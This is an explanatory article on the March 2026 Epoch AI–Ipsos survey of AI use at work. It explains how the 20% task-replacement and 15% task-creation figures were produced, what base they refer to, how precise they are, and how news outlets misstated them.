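# Task replacement and task creation in the April 2026 Epoch AI–Ipsos survey of AI at work

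## The survey and its two findings

In March 2026 the research nonprofit Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,021 adults in the United States about their use of artificial intelligence (AI). Most questions were about habits, such as which AI services people had used in the past week and who paid for them. Ipsos asked two questions about change at work only to employed people who had used AI in the past week. Of that group, 20% said an AI service now did parts of their job that they used to do themselves, and 15% said they had started new tasks at work that they would not have done without AI.

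Both numbers soon reached the press, along with broad conclusions that two yes-or-no questions only weakly support. In NBC News Clone's *AI has replaced work for 20% of full-time employees in the U.S*, a reformatted copy of an NBC News story, an AI policy expert describes "labor market restructuring happening in real time". Wilkins, in the Futurism news article *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work*, took the figures to suggest that AI was displacing human work faster than it was making workers more productive.

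### Who ran the survey and what it covered

Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* says the group set up the current organization after the success of a 2022 paper on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. It now keeps databases on AI hardware, investment and data centers, tests new models, studies the economics of AI and runs polls. Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with large AI companies, including Google, whose Gemini was one of the services in the survey.

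Ipsos, a French market research company, conducted the interviews through KnowledgePanel, an online panel. It recruits the panel's members by drawing postal addresses at random.

Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) gives the fieldwork dates as March 3 to 5, while Ipsos (2026), which includes the full questionnaire with the results, gives them as March 3 to 6. Epoch AI published its report, *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), on April 9, and Ipsos published a press release, *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), on April 13. Epoch AI ran a second survey in July and began a monthly tracker with the October wave of *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

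The questionnaire opened with a list of ten AI services, mostly chatbots and assistants. Half of American adults had used an AI service in the past week. ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 31% of adults, compared with 21% for Google Gemini and 11% for Microsoft Copilot.

Much of this use was light. Of the 1,032 people who had used AI that week, 34% had done so on a single day and 16% on nearly every day. Asked about their day of heaviest use, 62% said they had used AI for one or two quick tasks, and only 6% said they had used it repeatedly or relied on it throughout the day. Four in five had at some time used AI to look up information or get recommendations, and 59% to write or edit text. Just 9% had ever used an AI agent, a system that completes tasks autonomously. The workers who answered the two job questions therefore came from a group that mostly typed requests into a chatbot and seldom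 handed over a whole assignment.

The *employed AI users* are the 719 people who had used AI and had a job. About 46% of them had used AI mostly for personal matters that week, 26% mostly for work, and 25% about equally for both. Epoch AI combined the last two groups and reported that half of employed AI users used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. These 373 people are the *work users*.

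Employed AI users with paid access were more likely to use AI at work. Among those on free versions, 38% did so, compared with 58% of those who paid for a subscription themselves and 76% of those whose employer provided one. Epoch AI leaves the direction of causation open. Employers may bring AI into the workplace by buying it, or workers who reach the limits of a free version may get a paid one.

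Half of the work users relied entirely on a personal subscription or free access, and a third used only a service that their employer paid for or provided. The task changes covered by the two job questions can therefore begin when a worker starts using a chatbot, even if the firm has not decided to reorganize the job.

### Two questions, four percentages

Ipsos and Epoch AI used the same interviews, but the Ipsos release gives the answers of all employed AI users, while Epoch AI's report gives the answers of only those who use AI for work. In the table, *task replacement* means that a worker reports AI now does part of their job that they used to do themselves, and *task creation* means that a worker reports having started tasks that would not have happened without AI.

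| Base (the group of which the figure is a share) | People in the base | Task replacement | Task creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed AI users: people with a job who had used an AI service in the past week | 719 | 20% | 15% |
| Work users: employed AI users who used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes | 373 | 27% | 21% |

The 373 work users in the lower row are a subset of the 719. The row leaves out people who had used AI mostly for private purposes, and those people reported changes to their work less often. With groups of this size, sampling error alone could shift each figure by a few points.

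Many outlets presented the 20% and 15% as shares of full-time workers, as in Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026) and HRreview's *One in five workers say AI has replaced parts of their job*. The published base is instead employed people who had used AI in the past week.

The "no" answers got much less attention. Even among employed people who had used AI that week, 74% said that AI had not taken over any part of their job, and 79% said that they had not started new tasks because of it. Another 6% were not sure on each question.

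All four percentages also come from workers' own reports about their jobs, which neither organization compared with records of the work.

### A job and its tasks

A task is a single piece of work, such as taking the minutes of a meeting. A job is the set of tasks that one person does for an employer or in self-employment. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, uses a similar definition from the International Labour Organization.

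An executive secretary's job illustrates the difference. O*NET OnLine's *Executive Secretaries and Executive Administrative Assistants*, a page in the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists many tasks for the job. Secretaries greet visitors and decide whether they may see a particular person. They read incoming memos and reports to judge their significance and decide who should receive them. They also compile data and prepare papers for executives, record minutes, order supplies and process payroll information.

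Suppose an AI service starts to summarize the incoming reports, and the secretary reads the summaries instead. AI has taken over one task, but the secretary still has the job, meets the visitors and decides who should see each report. In the March survey, this secretary could truthfully answer yes when asked whether AI now does parts of the job.

Even here, what counts as a task depends on how finely one divides the work. O*NET OnLine treats reading a report, judging its significance and planning its distribution as one task. By that definition, the AI service has only helped with the task, since the secretary still does the judging and planning. Someone who counts reading as a separate task would say that AI has replaced it. The survey let respondents decide how to divide their work, guided only by the phrase "parts of your job".

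If software took over enough of the secretary's tasks, the employer might cut the post, ask one secretary to serve two executives, or keep the job and fill the free hours with other work. A yes in the survey is compatible with any of these outcomes. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), which reports on the July survey, also says that AI taking over a task does not necessarily mean it has displaced the worker. The headline of Wilkins's article, which has AI replacing work "for 20 Percent of Jobs", is easy to misread as a claim about job losses. Ipsos did not ask respondents whether they had lost a job to AI.

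### Automation and augmentation

In ordinary use, automation means that a machine does something a person used to do. Augmentation means that a person still does the work, but does more of it or does it better with the help of technology. Economists define both words more narrowly, and not always in the same way.

Epoch AI calls a yes to the first question "task automation" and a yes to the second "task augmentation". Its example of automation is an employee who has AI summarize a document that the employee would ordinarily have read. Its example of augmentation is a data analysis that would ordinarily have required the worker to know how to code.

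The secretary with the summaries fits the first example. For the second, suppose the same secretary asks an AI service to go through two years of travel invoices and work out which kinds of booking cost the most. This takes a short program that the secretary could not have written. If nobody in the office had ever done such an analysis, the secretary has gained a task without anyone losing one. The secretary could truthfully answer yes to both survey questions.

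Both examples are Epoch AI's illustrations, not respondents' own. Epoch AI did not collect detailed examples of the tasks respondents had in mind, so there is no way to tell how many of the yes answers resemble them. Both activities were common. Among all AI users, 41% had at some time used AI to summarize or analyze a long document or webpage, and 37% had used it for technical work such as math, data analysis or programming. But those figures include private use, and a person who summarizes a report with AI may still read it.

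The label "task augmentation" also covers less than the ordinary word "augmentation" does. Most people would call it augmentation if a secretary still wrote every letter but finished in half the time because AI suggested phrases. Wilkins also defines the word this way, as workers becoming more productive because they have access to AI tools. But the secretary has not started any new task, so they would have to answer no to the second question. Ipsos asked no other question that would have captured the change, such as whether people did their old tasks faster or better. Wilkins compares the 20% with the 15% and finds displacement ahead of augmentation, but the 15% leaves out the productivity gains by which he defines augmentation.

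Epoch AI's examples can also shift categories. The travel analysis is new to the secretary, but a colleague in the finance department may have done it every year until now, in which case the colleague has lost a task. The secretary who reads summaries may get through five times as many reports as before, which looks more like AI extending the secretary's work than taking some of it away.

### What the answers could settle

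Whether AI takes over tasks or adds to what workers can do affects pay and employment. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research on technological change as showing that tasks a new technology performs tend to lose value in the labor market, while tasks that complement it tend to gain value. The effect on the secretary therefore depends largely on whether the employer was paying mainly for reading reports or for deciding what to do with them.

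The March survey relies on workers' own reports, which raises the question of what two yes-or-no answers can show about whether AI substitutes for labor or extends it. Substitution means that the same result takes less human work, and extension means that the same people accomplish more than they could before, or something different.

Workers can report some of these changes reliably. The secretary knows better than anyone else who used to read the reports and who or what reads them now. The secretary is much less able to judge whether the travel analysis would otherwise have gone to a colleague or an outside contractor, and probably cannot say whether the firm will fill the next secretarial vacancy. In the story that NBC News Clone reproduces, Caroline Falkman Olsson, who helped lead the research for Epoch AI, said she saw both automation and augmentation in what people reported, but that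 researchers still had to find out how workplaces and tasks were actually changing.

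## How the sample was drawn and how precise it is

How well the 719 employed AI users represent a much larger group depends on how Ipsos found them, how it weighted their answers and how much the results could vary by chance.

### Recruiting by postal address

People can join KnowledgePanel only by invitation. Ipsos randomly selects addresses from the US Postal Service's delivery file, which covers nearly every household in the country. According to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel® A Methodological Overview*, it sends each address an invitation letter, a reminder postcard and a second letter, and calls if it can match a phone number to the address. Ipsos gives households without internet access a free device and connection. The panel has 60,000 members, according to Ipsos' *Panel Book* (2026).

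Many other online polls rely on opt-in samples, whose members sign up through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys. People who spend a lot of time online and like trying new products are more likely to be in these samples, which is a particular problem for a poll about AI. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel® Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025) cites research from 2011 in which opt-in panelists were more likely than the general population to say they try new products before other people do. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) reports that in 2023 data from Germany, the share of regular ChatGPT users was twice as high among people recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements as among people recruited from a random-sample survey.

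Random invitations reduce this self-selection because AI enthusiasts cannot volunteer for KnowledgePanel. The people Ipsos invites can still refuse, so some self-selection remains.

For *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three panels recruited by address and three opt-in samples, then compared the answers with official statistics. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the address-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The opt-in samples understated the share of adults who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12 points, which would be a serious flaw in a survey about jobs. Pew did not name the companies it tested, so its results apply to address-based panels in general and not to KnowledgePanel specifically.

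For each survey, Ipsos selects a sample of panel members and emails them a link. Epoch AI gives March 5 as the closing date of the March survey, while Ipsos gives March 6, and neither explains the difference. One stored version of the Ipsos release dated the interviews April 3–6. An early version of the Ipsos questionnaire and results had March on its first page but April in its closing note, which Ipsos later changed to March. April was probably a typing error, and none of these differences affects the percentages.

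### Epoch AI's earlier poll

For Epoch AI's first poll on AI use, the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed 5,660 adults online between November 25 and December 3, 2025, compared with 2,021 adults in the March survey. Based on sample size alone, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points in the first poll and 1.8 points in the March survey, at the 90% confidence level.

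Epoch AI describes the earlier Blue Rose poll only as an online survey and doesn't mention random recruitment by address, which it stresses for KnowledgePanel. Blue Rose weighted its results to represent registered voters, while Ipsos weighted to all adults. About 60% of the Blue Rose participants had used AI in the past week, compared with 51% of the March participants. Because the polls differ in these ways, this gap is not evidence that AI use fell over the winter.

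The first poll also provides no baseline for the job questions, because its questionnaire, Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, included a question about whether people had used AI to help with their work but none about tasks that AI had taken over or made possible.

### Weighting

Some groups answer surveys more readily than others, so pollsters give more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented groups.

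Suppose a quarter of a country's adults have a college degree, but a poll of 100 people includes 50 graduates and 50 others. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.5, and everyone else gets a weight of 1.5. If 20 of the graduates and 10 of the others answer yes to a question, the raw result is 30%. The weighted number of yes answers is 20 × 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 25, so the weighted result is 25%.

The March weights adjusted for more characteristics: gender by age, race and ethnicity, education, census region, metropolitan status, household income, 2024 vote choice and political party identification. Ipsos took the demographic targets from the Census Bureau's March 2025 Current Population Survey. It based the party identification targets on a separate annual survey and its own panel data. Ipsos adjusts the weights to match the targets for one characteristic after another, repeats the cycle, and then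 trims extreme weights.

The vote variable included people who did not vote. This helps because address-based panels are known to overstate turnout. All three that Pew tested overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points.

The March sample needed only slight adjustment, mainly because Ipsos corrects most imbalances earlier, by giving panel members from underrepresented groups a higher chance of selection for each survey. Ipsos reports a design effect of 1.02, meaning weighting and other features of the design made the variance of the results about 2% larger than in a simple random sample of the same size.

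The weighting variables did not include employment or internet use. The weights can therefore give young men or college graduates their proper share of the sample, but they cannot correct the result if the young men who respond use AI more than those who do not respond.

### Checks on the answers

Some people may not know whether they have used an AI service, because companies build AI into products they already use. Respondents who picked Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok or Perplexity therefore got a follow-up question about how they had accessed it. Of the 264 Gemini users, who could choose more than one answer, 39% had typed a question into Gemini itself and 47% had seen an AI-generated answer at the top of ordinary Google search results. Of the 184 Copilot users, 61% had used it inside another Microsoft product such as Word or Teams.

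Epoch AI calls this a validation question, but Ipsos defined AI users by their answers to the first question. Someone whose only contact with AI that week was a summary above search results could therefore count as a user and, if employed, be asked the two job questions.

According to Epoch AI's documentation for the October wave, the list of services included a fictitious one as another check, to catch inattentive respondents, and before delivering the data Ipsos removes anyone who selects it. "Clarity AI" in the March list and "Clarity by Axiom AI" in the Blue Rose list probably served the same purpose, although neither questionnaire identifies them as fictitious.

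If so, Ipsos did not remove everyone who fell for it from its published March results. Those results include a few people (less than 0.5% of the sample) who said they had used Clarity AI in the past week, and 25 who said they had a paid subscription to it. Epoch AI says it removed "a small set of non-valid responses" from its own analysis, but does not say how many or by what rule. For the July survey, Ipsos (2026) reports removing 3 of 1,106 workers because of poor data quality.

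Careless answers matter here because both job questions could be answered with a simple yes. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* found that people who answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions made up 8% of the opt-in samples but only 1% to 2% of the address-based panels. If 2% of the 719 employed AI users had said yes regardless of the question, they would account for about 14 of the roughly 144 yes answers on task replacement. At 8%, the figure would be about 58.

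### From percentages to intervals

Epoch AI calculates each percentage as a weighted proportion:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the estimated share, $w_i$ is the weight of respondent $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that respondent chose the answer and 0 if not. $\sum_i$ means the sum over everyone in the base. In the graduate example, the formula gives 25 divided by 100.

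Unequal weights make a result less precise, because it depends more heavily on some people's answers than on others'. The Kish effective sample size, $n_\text{eff}$, expresses the loss as a smaller number of respondents:

$$n_\text{eff} = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the weights of the $n$ people in the base. For the 100 people in the example, the formula gives 100² / (50 × 0.5² + 50 × 1.5²) = 80, so the weighted poll is about as precise as an unweighted poll of 80 people. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting survey data, points out that Kish's approach assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers, so the result is an approximation.

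Epoch AI then computes a Wilson score interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. It can be written as:

$$\frac{2n_\text{eff}\,\hat{p} + z^2 \pm z\sqrt{z^2 + 4n_\text{eff}\,\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}}{2(n_\text{eff} + z^2)}$$

The number $z$ is 1.645 for a 90% confidence level and 1.96 for 95%. If Ipsos repeated the survey many times in the same way, about 90% of the 90% intervals would contain the share it would find by applying the same method to an unlimited number of people.

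For task replacement among employed AI users, $\hat{p}$ is 0.20. With an effective sample size of 719, the numerator is 290.3 ± 35.4 and the denominator is 1,443.4, so the interval runs from 17.7% to 22.6%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Result | Base | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task replacement, 20% | 719 employed AI users | 17.7% to 22.6% | 17.2% to 23.1% |
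| Task creation, 15% | 719 employed AI users | 12.9% to 17.3% | 12.6% to 17.8% |
| Task replacement, 27% | 373 work users | 23.4% to 30.9% | 22.7% to 31.7% |
| Task creation, 21% | 373 work users | 17.7% to 24.7% | 17.2% to 25.4% |

These calculations use the full number of people in each base. The effective sample sizes are somewhat smaller, but if the design effect of 1.02 also holds for these groups, using them would widen each 90% interval by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Rounding matters more, because a published 20% could be anything between 19.5% and 20.5%, which could move both ends of the interval by about half a point.

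The choice of formula makes little difference here. The simpler Wald interval, which Epoch AI used for the Blue Rose poll, would run from 17.5% to 22.5% for the first row. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) explains that the two intervals converge as samples grow. Epoch AI adopted the Wilson interval for the March data in August 2026 because its previous method could produce impossible negative values for small subgroups.

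The intervals also do not show whether replacement was more common than creation, because the same people answered both questions and a test of the difference has to account for that.

### The published margin of error

Ipsos gives a margin of error of plus or minus 2.2 points at the 95% level, but only for results based on all 2,021 adults. The usual formula for a result of 50%, where sampling error is largest, reproduces this margin:

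$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{1.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{2021}} \approx 0.022$$

The margin rises from 2.2 points for 2,021 people to 3.7 for 719 and 5.1 for 373. Margins are smaller for results further from 50%, but those for the job questions still exceed 2.2 points. The published margin would put the 27% between 24.8% and 29.2%, a range about half as wide as the 95% interval in the table. Ipsos notes that the margin is higher for subgroups.

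### Errors outside the intervals

Most people whom Ipsos invites to join KnowledgePanel never do. In *Who's Left Out?*, Barlas and Thomas (2021) examined this problem for Ipsos. In one recruitment wave in 2019, 40,000 addresses yielded 2,019 recruits, or 5%. After another wave, Ipsos sent a survey to 3,300 households that had not joined, using a different brand name and offering a cash incentive, and 866 responded.

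Barlas and Thomas found few differences between the people who had not joined and the recruits, and concluded that nonresponse bias was a minimal concern for the characteristics they examined. But two of the differences are relevant to a survey about AI at work. Among those who had not joined, 23% spent an hour or less online in a typical week, compared with 12% of recruits, and 49% worked full time, compared with 42% of recruits. If lighter internet users are less likely to use AI for their jobs, the March percentages could be somewhat too high.

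Panel members can also ignore a particular survey. When Brookings (2022) used KnowledgePanel for a study of rural broadband, only 972 of the 2,012 invited members completed the questionnaire in almost two months. Ipsos has not published a completion rate with the March results. The March survey closed within days, which may have favored people who check their email often.

Ipsos recruits Spanish speakers to the panel, but it conducted the March survey only in English, which also excluded people who could not answer in English. Weighting can bring Hispanic respondents up to their share of the population, but English speakers then represent people who speak mainly Spanish, who may have different jobs and use AI differently.

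The intervals also don't account for people misunderstanding the questions or answering them incorrectly. Some respondents may have said that AI now does part of their job when it only helps them do it, and others may not have realized that a feature in their office software was AI. Interviewing more people would narrow the intervals but would not correct either mistake.

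## Which workers the percentages describe

The two job questions went only to workers who had used AI in the past week, and a larger sample would not change that. Many news articles left out this condition. Among employed AI users, 20% reported task replacement, but among all employed American adults, the share was probably 11% or 12%.

### From 2,021 adults to 719 workers

The 989 people who named no AI service in the opening question, including a few who skipped it, got no further questions about how they used AI. The other 1,032 included 313 people who had no job. Ipsos lists the remaining 719, the employed AI users, as the base for both job questions.

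| Group | People | Share of the sample | What Ipsos asked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 2,021 | 100% | Which AI services they had used in the past week, and which paid subscriptions they had |
| AI users | 1,032 | 51% | How often, how heavily and for what purposes they used AI |
| Employed AI users | 719 | 36% | Whether they used AI mostly for work or for personal matters, and the questions on task replacement and task creation |
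| Work users | 373 | 18% | Whether their employer paid for the AI service they used at work |

Work users answered the same job questions as the rest of the 719 respondents, and the 27% and 21% that Epoch AI reported come from the work users' answers.

The published March questionnaire has no question about employment. Epoch AI explains in its documentation for the October wave that employment status came from Ipsos's profile of each panel member, and that "employed" meant working full time or part time. Ipsos probably used the same method in March. If so, it may have asked a few people who had recently lost their jobs the job questions, and missed a few who had just found one.

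The one-week limit also excluded some people whose work AI has changed. An accountant who uses AI only for quarterly reports, for example, would not have been asked the question if they hadn't used AI that week, even if it now does part of their job. The survey included people who had only seen an AI summary above their search results. They have little reason to report any change at work, so including them lowers the percentages.

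### How news outlets described the group

The Ipsos press release correctly gives the 20% as a share of "employed AI users". Neither the release nor Epoch AI's April report mentions full-time workers.

Several articles, including Wilkins's, nevertheless gave the lower pair, 20% and 15%, as shares of full-time workers. More than six weeks after the Ipsos release, McCann (2026), in *Study Finds 1 in 5 Workers Say AI Has Replaced Part*, still wrote on the trade news site UC Today that one in five full-time workers had seen AI replace parts of their role. Some headlines were broader. The one at Allwork.Space refers to "1 in 5 Workers", which includes part-time workers but also omits the condition that they had used AI.

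Among the outlets that reported the higher pair, The Washington Informer came close to the correct base, describing the 27% and 21% as shares of workers who rely on AI for job-related tasks. "Rely on" is a little too strong, because someone whose only AI use that week was asking a chatbot one question about work counts as a work user. The description also seems to include people who used AI for their job but used it more for private matters, whom Epoch AI excluded from this group.

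CoinGeek reported the same two figures as shares of "those surveyed". If that were correct, about 546 of the 2,021 respondents would have reported task replacement. About 101 work users actually reported it, or 5% of everyone surveyed.

Supercar Blondie's *Research finds AI has already automated job tasks* used figures for two different groups. Its headline refers to one in five US workers, which matches the 20%, but its text says that 27% of "those who used AI" had seen AI replace parts of their jobs. The 27% covers only work users. Of the 1,032 people who had used AI, 313 had no job and were not asked the question, and another 346 had a job but were not work users.

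### Checking the full-time label

Neither Epoch AI nor Ipsos has published a table that separates full-time from part-time workers, but readers can use official employment figures to check whether 20% could be right for all full-time workers.

About 144 people answered yes, which is 20% of 719. The number is approximate because the 20% is weighted and the 719 is not, but the weights in this survey were close to equal.

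The other number is how many full-time workers were in the sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the US government's monthly jobs report, counts 133.8 million full-time workers in March 2026. That includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who were too young for the survey, but the Bureau counted an average of only 238,000 full-time workers of that age in 2025. Without them, full-time workers make up about 50.3% of the 265.5 million adults in the official population figures, which leave out people on active military duty or in institutions such as prisons. A sample of 2,021 adults that matched those figures would include about 1,016 full-time workers.

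If all 144 people who reported task replacement worked full-time, they would make up about 14% of the 1,016 full-time workers. A 20% share would require about 203 people. About 108 people reported task creation, which would be at most 11% of full-time workers, compared with the 15% in the news articles. Some of the people who said yes probably worked part-time, which would make the true shares lower.

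Ipsos did not weight the sample by employment, so the real number of full-time workers in it could differ from 1,016. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 8,750 adults in September 2025 and found that 47% worked full time. At that rate, the March sample would include about 950 full-time workers, and the maximum for task replacement would be 15%. Among the KnowledgePanel recruits whom Barlas and Thomas studied, 42% worked full time, which would mean about 849 full-time workers and a maximum of 17%. The task replacement figure could reach 20% only if no more than 719 people in the sample, or 36%, worked full time and all the yes answers came from them.

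These calculations assume that full-time workers who had not used AI in the past week would have answered no. Some would probably have answered yes, but yes answers would have to be very common among them for the 20% figure to hold for all full-time workers. If full-time workers are as common among employed AI users as among all employed adults, about 420 full-time workers in the sample had not used AI that week. About 59 of them, or one in seven, would have to say that an AI service now did part of their job, in addition to all 144 people who did say yes.

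A narrower claim, about full-time workers who had used AI in the past week, could be roughly correct. About 83% of employed American adults work full time, and the same share of the 719 employed AI users would be 597 people. If part-time workers said yes as often as full-time workers, the rate among these 597 people would be 20%. It would be 22% if part-time workers said yes half as often, and 24% if none of them did. Most of the error in the news articles therefore comes from leaving out the condition about AI use, and much less comes from adding the words "full-time".

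### Estimates for all employed adults

Neither Epoch AI nor Ipsos has published a March survey figure for the share of everyone with a job who has lost tasks to AI, although readers will probably take "one in five workers" to mean that. The estimates below are rough calculations from their published results and employment statistics, not survey findings.

Calculating these percentages requires the number of employed people in the sample, including those who had not used AI. In March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 160.9 million of the 265.5 million adults had a job, or 60.6%. Pew Research Center found 61%. In the July survey, for which Ipsos drew 1,747 adults from the same panel, 1,106 were employed, or 63%.

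With these shares, the March sample would include between 1,225 and 1,279 employed people. Between 506 and 560 of them had not used AI in the past week and did not get the job questions. If all of them count as not reporting a change, the estimate for task replacement is:

$$\frac{0.20 \times 719}{1225} \approx 11.7\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{0.20 \times 719}{1279} \approx 11.2\%$$

The same calculation for task creation gives 8.8% or 8.4%. So about 11% to 12% of employed adults would report task replacement, and 8% to 9% would report task creation.

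Sampling error makes these ranges wider. Scaled down the same way, the 90% intervals for employed AI users become roughly 10% to 13% of employed adults for task replacement and 7% to 10% for task creation. Neither range accounts for the chance that the sample included an unusual number of workers or AI users.

Counting people who had not used AI as answering no probably makes the estimates somewhat too low. These nonusers include the accountant with the quarterly reports and workers whose employer has installed AI in software that they do not think of as an AI service. If 5% of the 506 employed nonusers would have reported task replacement, that would add about 25 yes answers and raise the estimate from about 12% to 14%. Like the published percentages, the calculation also counts the 6% of employed AI users who were not sure as not reporting a change.

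Nationally, 11% to 12% of employed adults is about 18 to 19 million people. Taking 20% of all full-time workers instead gives about 27 million, but this uses the wrong base and overstates the number of people who say AI does part of their job by about 8 million.

The 373 work users would be 29% to 30% of all employed people in the sample. The half in Epoch AI's report is a share of employed people who had used AI that week, but CoinGeek reported that half of employed Americans now use AI for work and personal tasks.

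In its later July survey, Epoch AI found that one in five workers delegates tasks to AI. That figure does represent a share of all employed adults, but Epoch AI asked about work that used to go to other people.

### Why a narrower group gives a higher figure

The published results also make it possible to estimate how often the remaining employed AI users, those outside Epoch AI's narrower group, said yes. Nearly all of them had used AI mostly for personal matters, and a few were not sure how they had used it or skipped the question. Work users make up 51% of employed AI users after weighting, and the others 49%. The overall 20% must therefore be a weighted average of the 27% among work users and the unknown rate $r$ among the others:

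$$20\% = 0.51 \times 27\% + 0.49 \times r$$

This gives an $r$ of about 13%. For task creation, the same equation with 15% and 21% gives about 9%. Because the published figures are whole numbers, the true rates could be from 11% to 14% for task replacement and from 7% to 10% for task creation. Epoch AI removed some invalid responses before its analysis, so its results and Ipsos's may not come from exactly the same people.

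Work users were thus about twice as likely as the others to report either kind of change. People who used AI mostly for personal matters could still report changes at work, because they may also have used it for some work and the job questions were not limited to the past week. For example, a teacher who spent that week planning a vacation with ChatGPT may have been using it to write quizzes since the fall.

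When Epoch AI left these people out, the share reporting task replacement rose from 20% to 27%, with no change in anyone's answers. Adding people who had not used AI lowers the share. The table shows how much the result depends on the group. The calculated figures for full-time workers, all employed adults and all adults count everyone who was not asked the job questions as not reporting a change.

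| Group | Task replacement | Task creation | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work users | 27% | 21% | Published by Epoch AI |
| Employed AI users | 20% | 15% | Published by Ipsos |
| Employed AI users who are not work users | about 13% | about 9% | Calculated |
| Full-time workers | at most about 14% | at most about 11% | Calculated |
| All employed adults | 11% to 12% | 8% to 9% | Calculated |
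| All adults | about 7% | about 5% | Calculated |

The most useful figure depends on the question. The 27% and 21% are the best guide for a company that is about to give its staff an AI service and wants to know what has happened to people who already use one for work. An economist studying how far AI has changed work across the country needs the shares of all employed adults, because those include workers who never use AI.

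The choice between percentages of AI users and percentages of all workers also affects comparisons over time. Suppose a company has 100 workers. In the first year, 50 of them use AI in a typical week, and 10 of them say that it now does part of their job. That is 20% of the users and 10% of the workforce. A year later, 80 workers use AI and 14 of them say the same. The share among users has fallen to 17.5%, because many of the new users have just started, while the share of the workforce has risen to 14%. If a later survey found fewer than 20% of employed AI users reporting task replacement, AI could still have taken over parts of more people's jobs.

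## What the two questions ask and what a yes can mean

Ipsos asked employed AI users whether there were any "parts of your job" that they used to do themselves and that an AI service "now does for you". It next asked whether they had started "new tasks at work that you wouldn't have done without AI services". Respondents could answer each question with yes, no or not sure.

Neither question contains the word "replaced", which Epoch AI used in its report and many headlines repeated. The phrase "does for you" sounds more like help, and such differences in wording can change a result by several percentage points. In an example from Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 51% of respondents favored letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favored letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide". Fewer workers might have said yes if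 Ipsos had asked whether AI had replaced part of their job.

In its press release, Ipsos also changed "new tasks" in the task creation question to "new responsibilities". Someone who uses AI to make a chart for the first time has a new task, but few people would call it a new responsibility.

### Memory and guesswork

The task replacement question requires workers to remember what they did before and compare it with what they do now. The task creation question also requires them to judge what they would be doing if there were no AI services, which nobody can observe.

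Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, studied similar questions about politics and found that people asked how their opinion has changed often report the opinion they hold now. In a 2017 poll in Alabama, for example, 29% of voters said allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think many of these voters meant they supported him anyway. In experiments, people exaggerated the change less if they could state their current opinion first.

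Workers could make the same mistake. Suppose someone started a job last year and has always had AI write the weekly status report. The correct answer to the task replacement question is no, because they never wrote the report themselves, but they might say yes because AI writes it now. Such mistakes would make the 20% too high, but the order of the March questionnaire probably limited their number, because respondents had already described their current AI use in detail, including whether it was mostly for work.

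The share reporting task replacement could also fall over time even as AI does more. As more people start jobs in which AI has always done some of the work, fewer can truthfully say that they used to do that work themselves.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking about cause and effect in two steps. They asked 4,034 people how strongly they supported the impeachment of Donald Trump, and then how they would have answered if they had not known that he withheld military aid from Ukraine while urging its president to investigate the Biden family. 72% gave the same answer both times. In other tests, the two-step method came closer to the results of randomized experiments than direct questions about change did. Direct questions also gave the wrong direction for the effect far more often. The four small corrections in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* do not change this finding.

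People still sometimes guessed wrong about what they would have thought, so Graham and Coppock treat the answers as beliefs about cause and effect. Likewise, the 15% is the share of employed AI users who believe AI led them to new tasks. Ipsos did not split the question into steps, so respondents had to think of new tasks and imagine their work without AI at the same time.

The questions also do not say what period to compare with. One respondent may have compared their job with how it was the previous summer, and another with how it was before ChatGPT. The March questionnaire does not define "AI service" either, though the list in the opening question gave respondents some idea. In the October wave, Epoch AI told respondents that the term meant consumer products such as ChatGPT and Copilot, and defined work as anything done to earn money.

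### Four invented workers

An analyst at an investment firm used to read 40 company reports every quarter. An AI service now summarizes them, and she reads in full only the five that look unusual. She would probably say yes to the task replacement question. A colleague who works the same way could say no, because he sees his job as finding unusual companies and he still does that.

Her answer to the task creation question depends on what she does with the time AI frees up. If she uses it to visit companies, which she never had time to do before, she could truthfully say yes, even though AI does not help with the visits. In Epoch AI's example, AI supplies a skill the worker lacks, but the question's wording also covers new tasks for which AI only freed up the time.

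A marketer who cannot program might start using an AI service to write code for web pages, which he used to request from a developer at his company. He would say yes to the task creation question and no to the task replacement question, because he had never written code before. If Ipsos interviewed the developer, she would probably also say no to the task replacement question, because a colleague now does the work with AI's help. Work that moved from one employee to another would then appear in the survey only as task creation.

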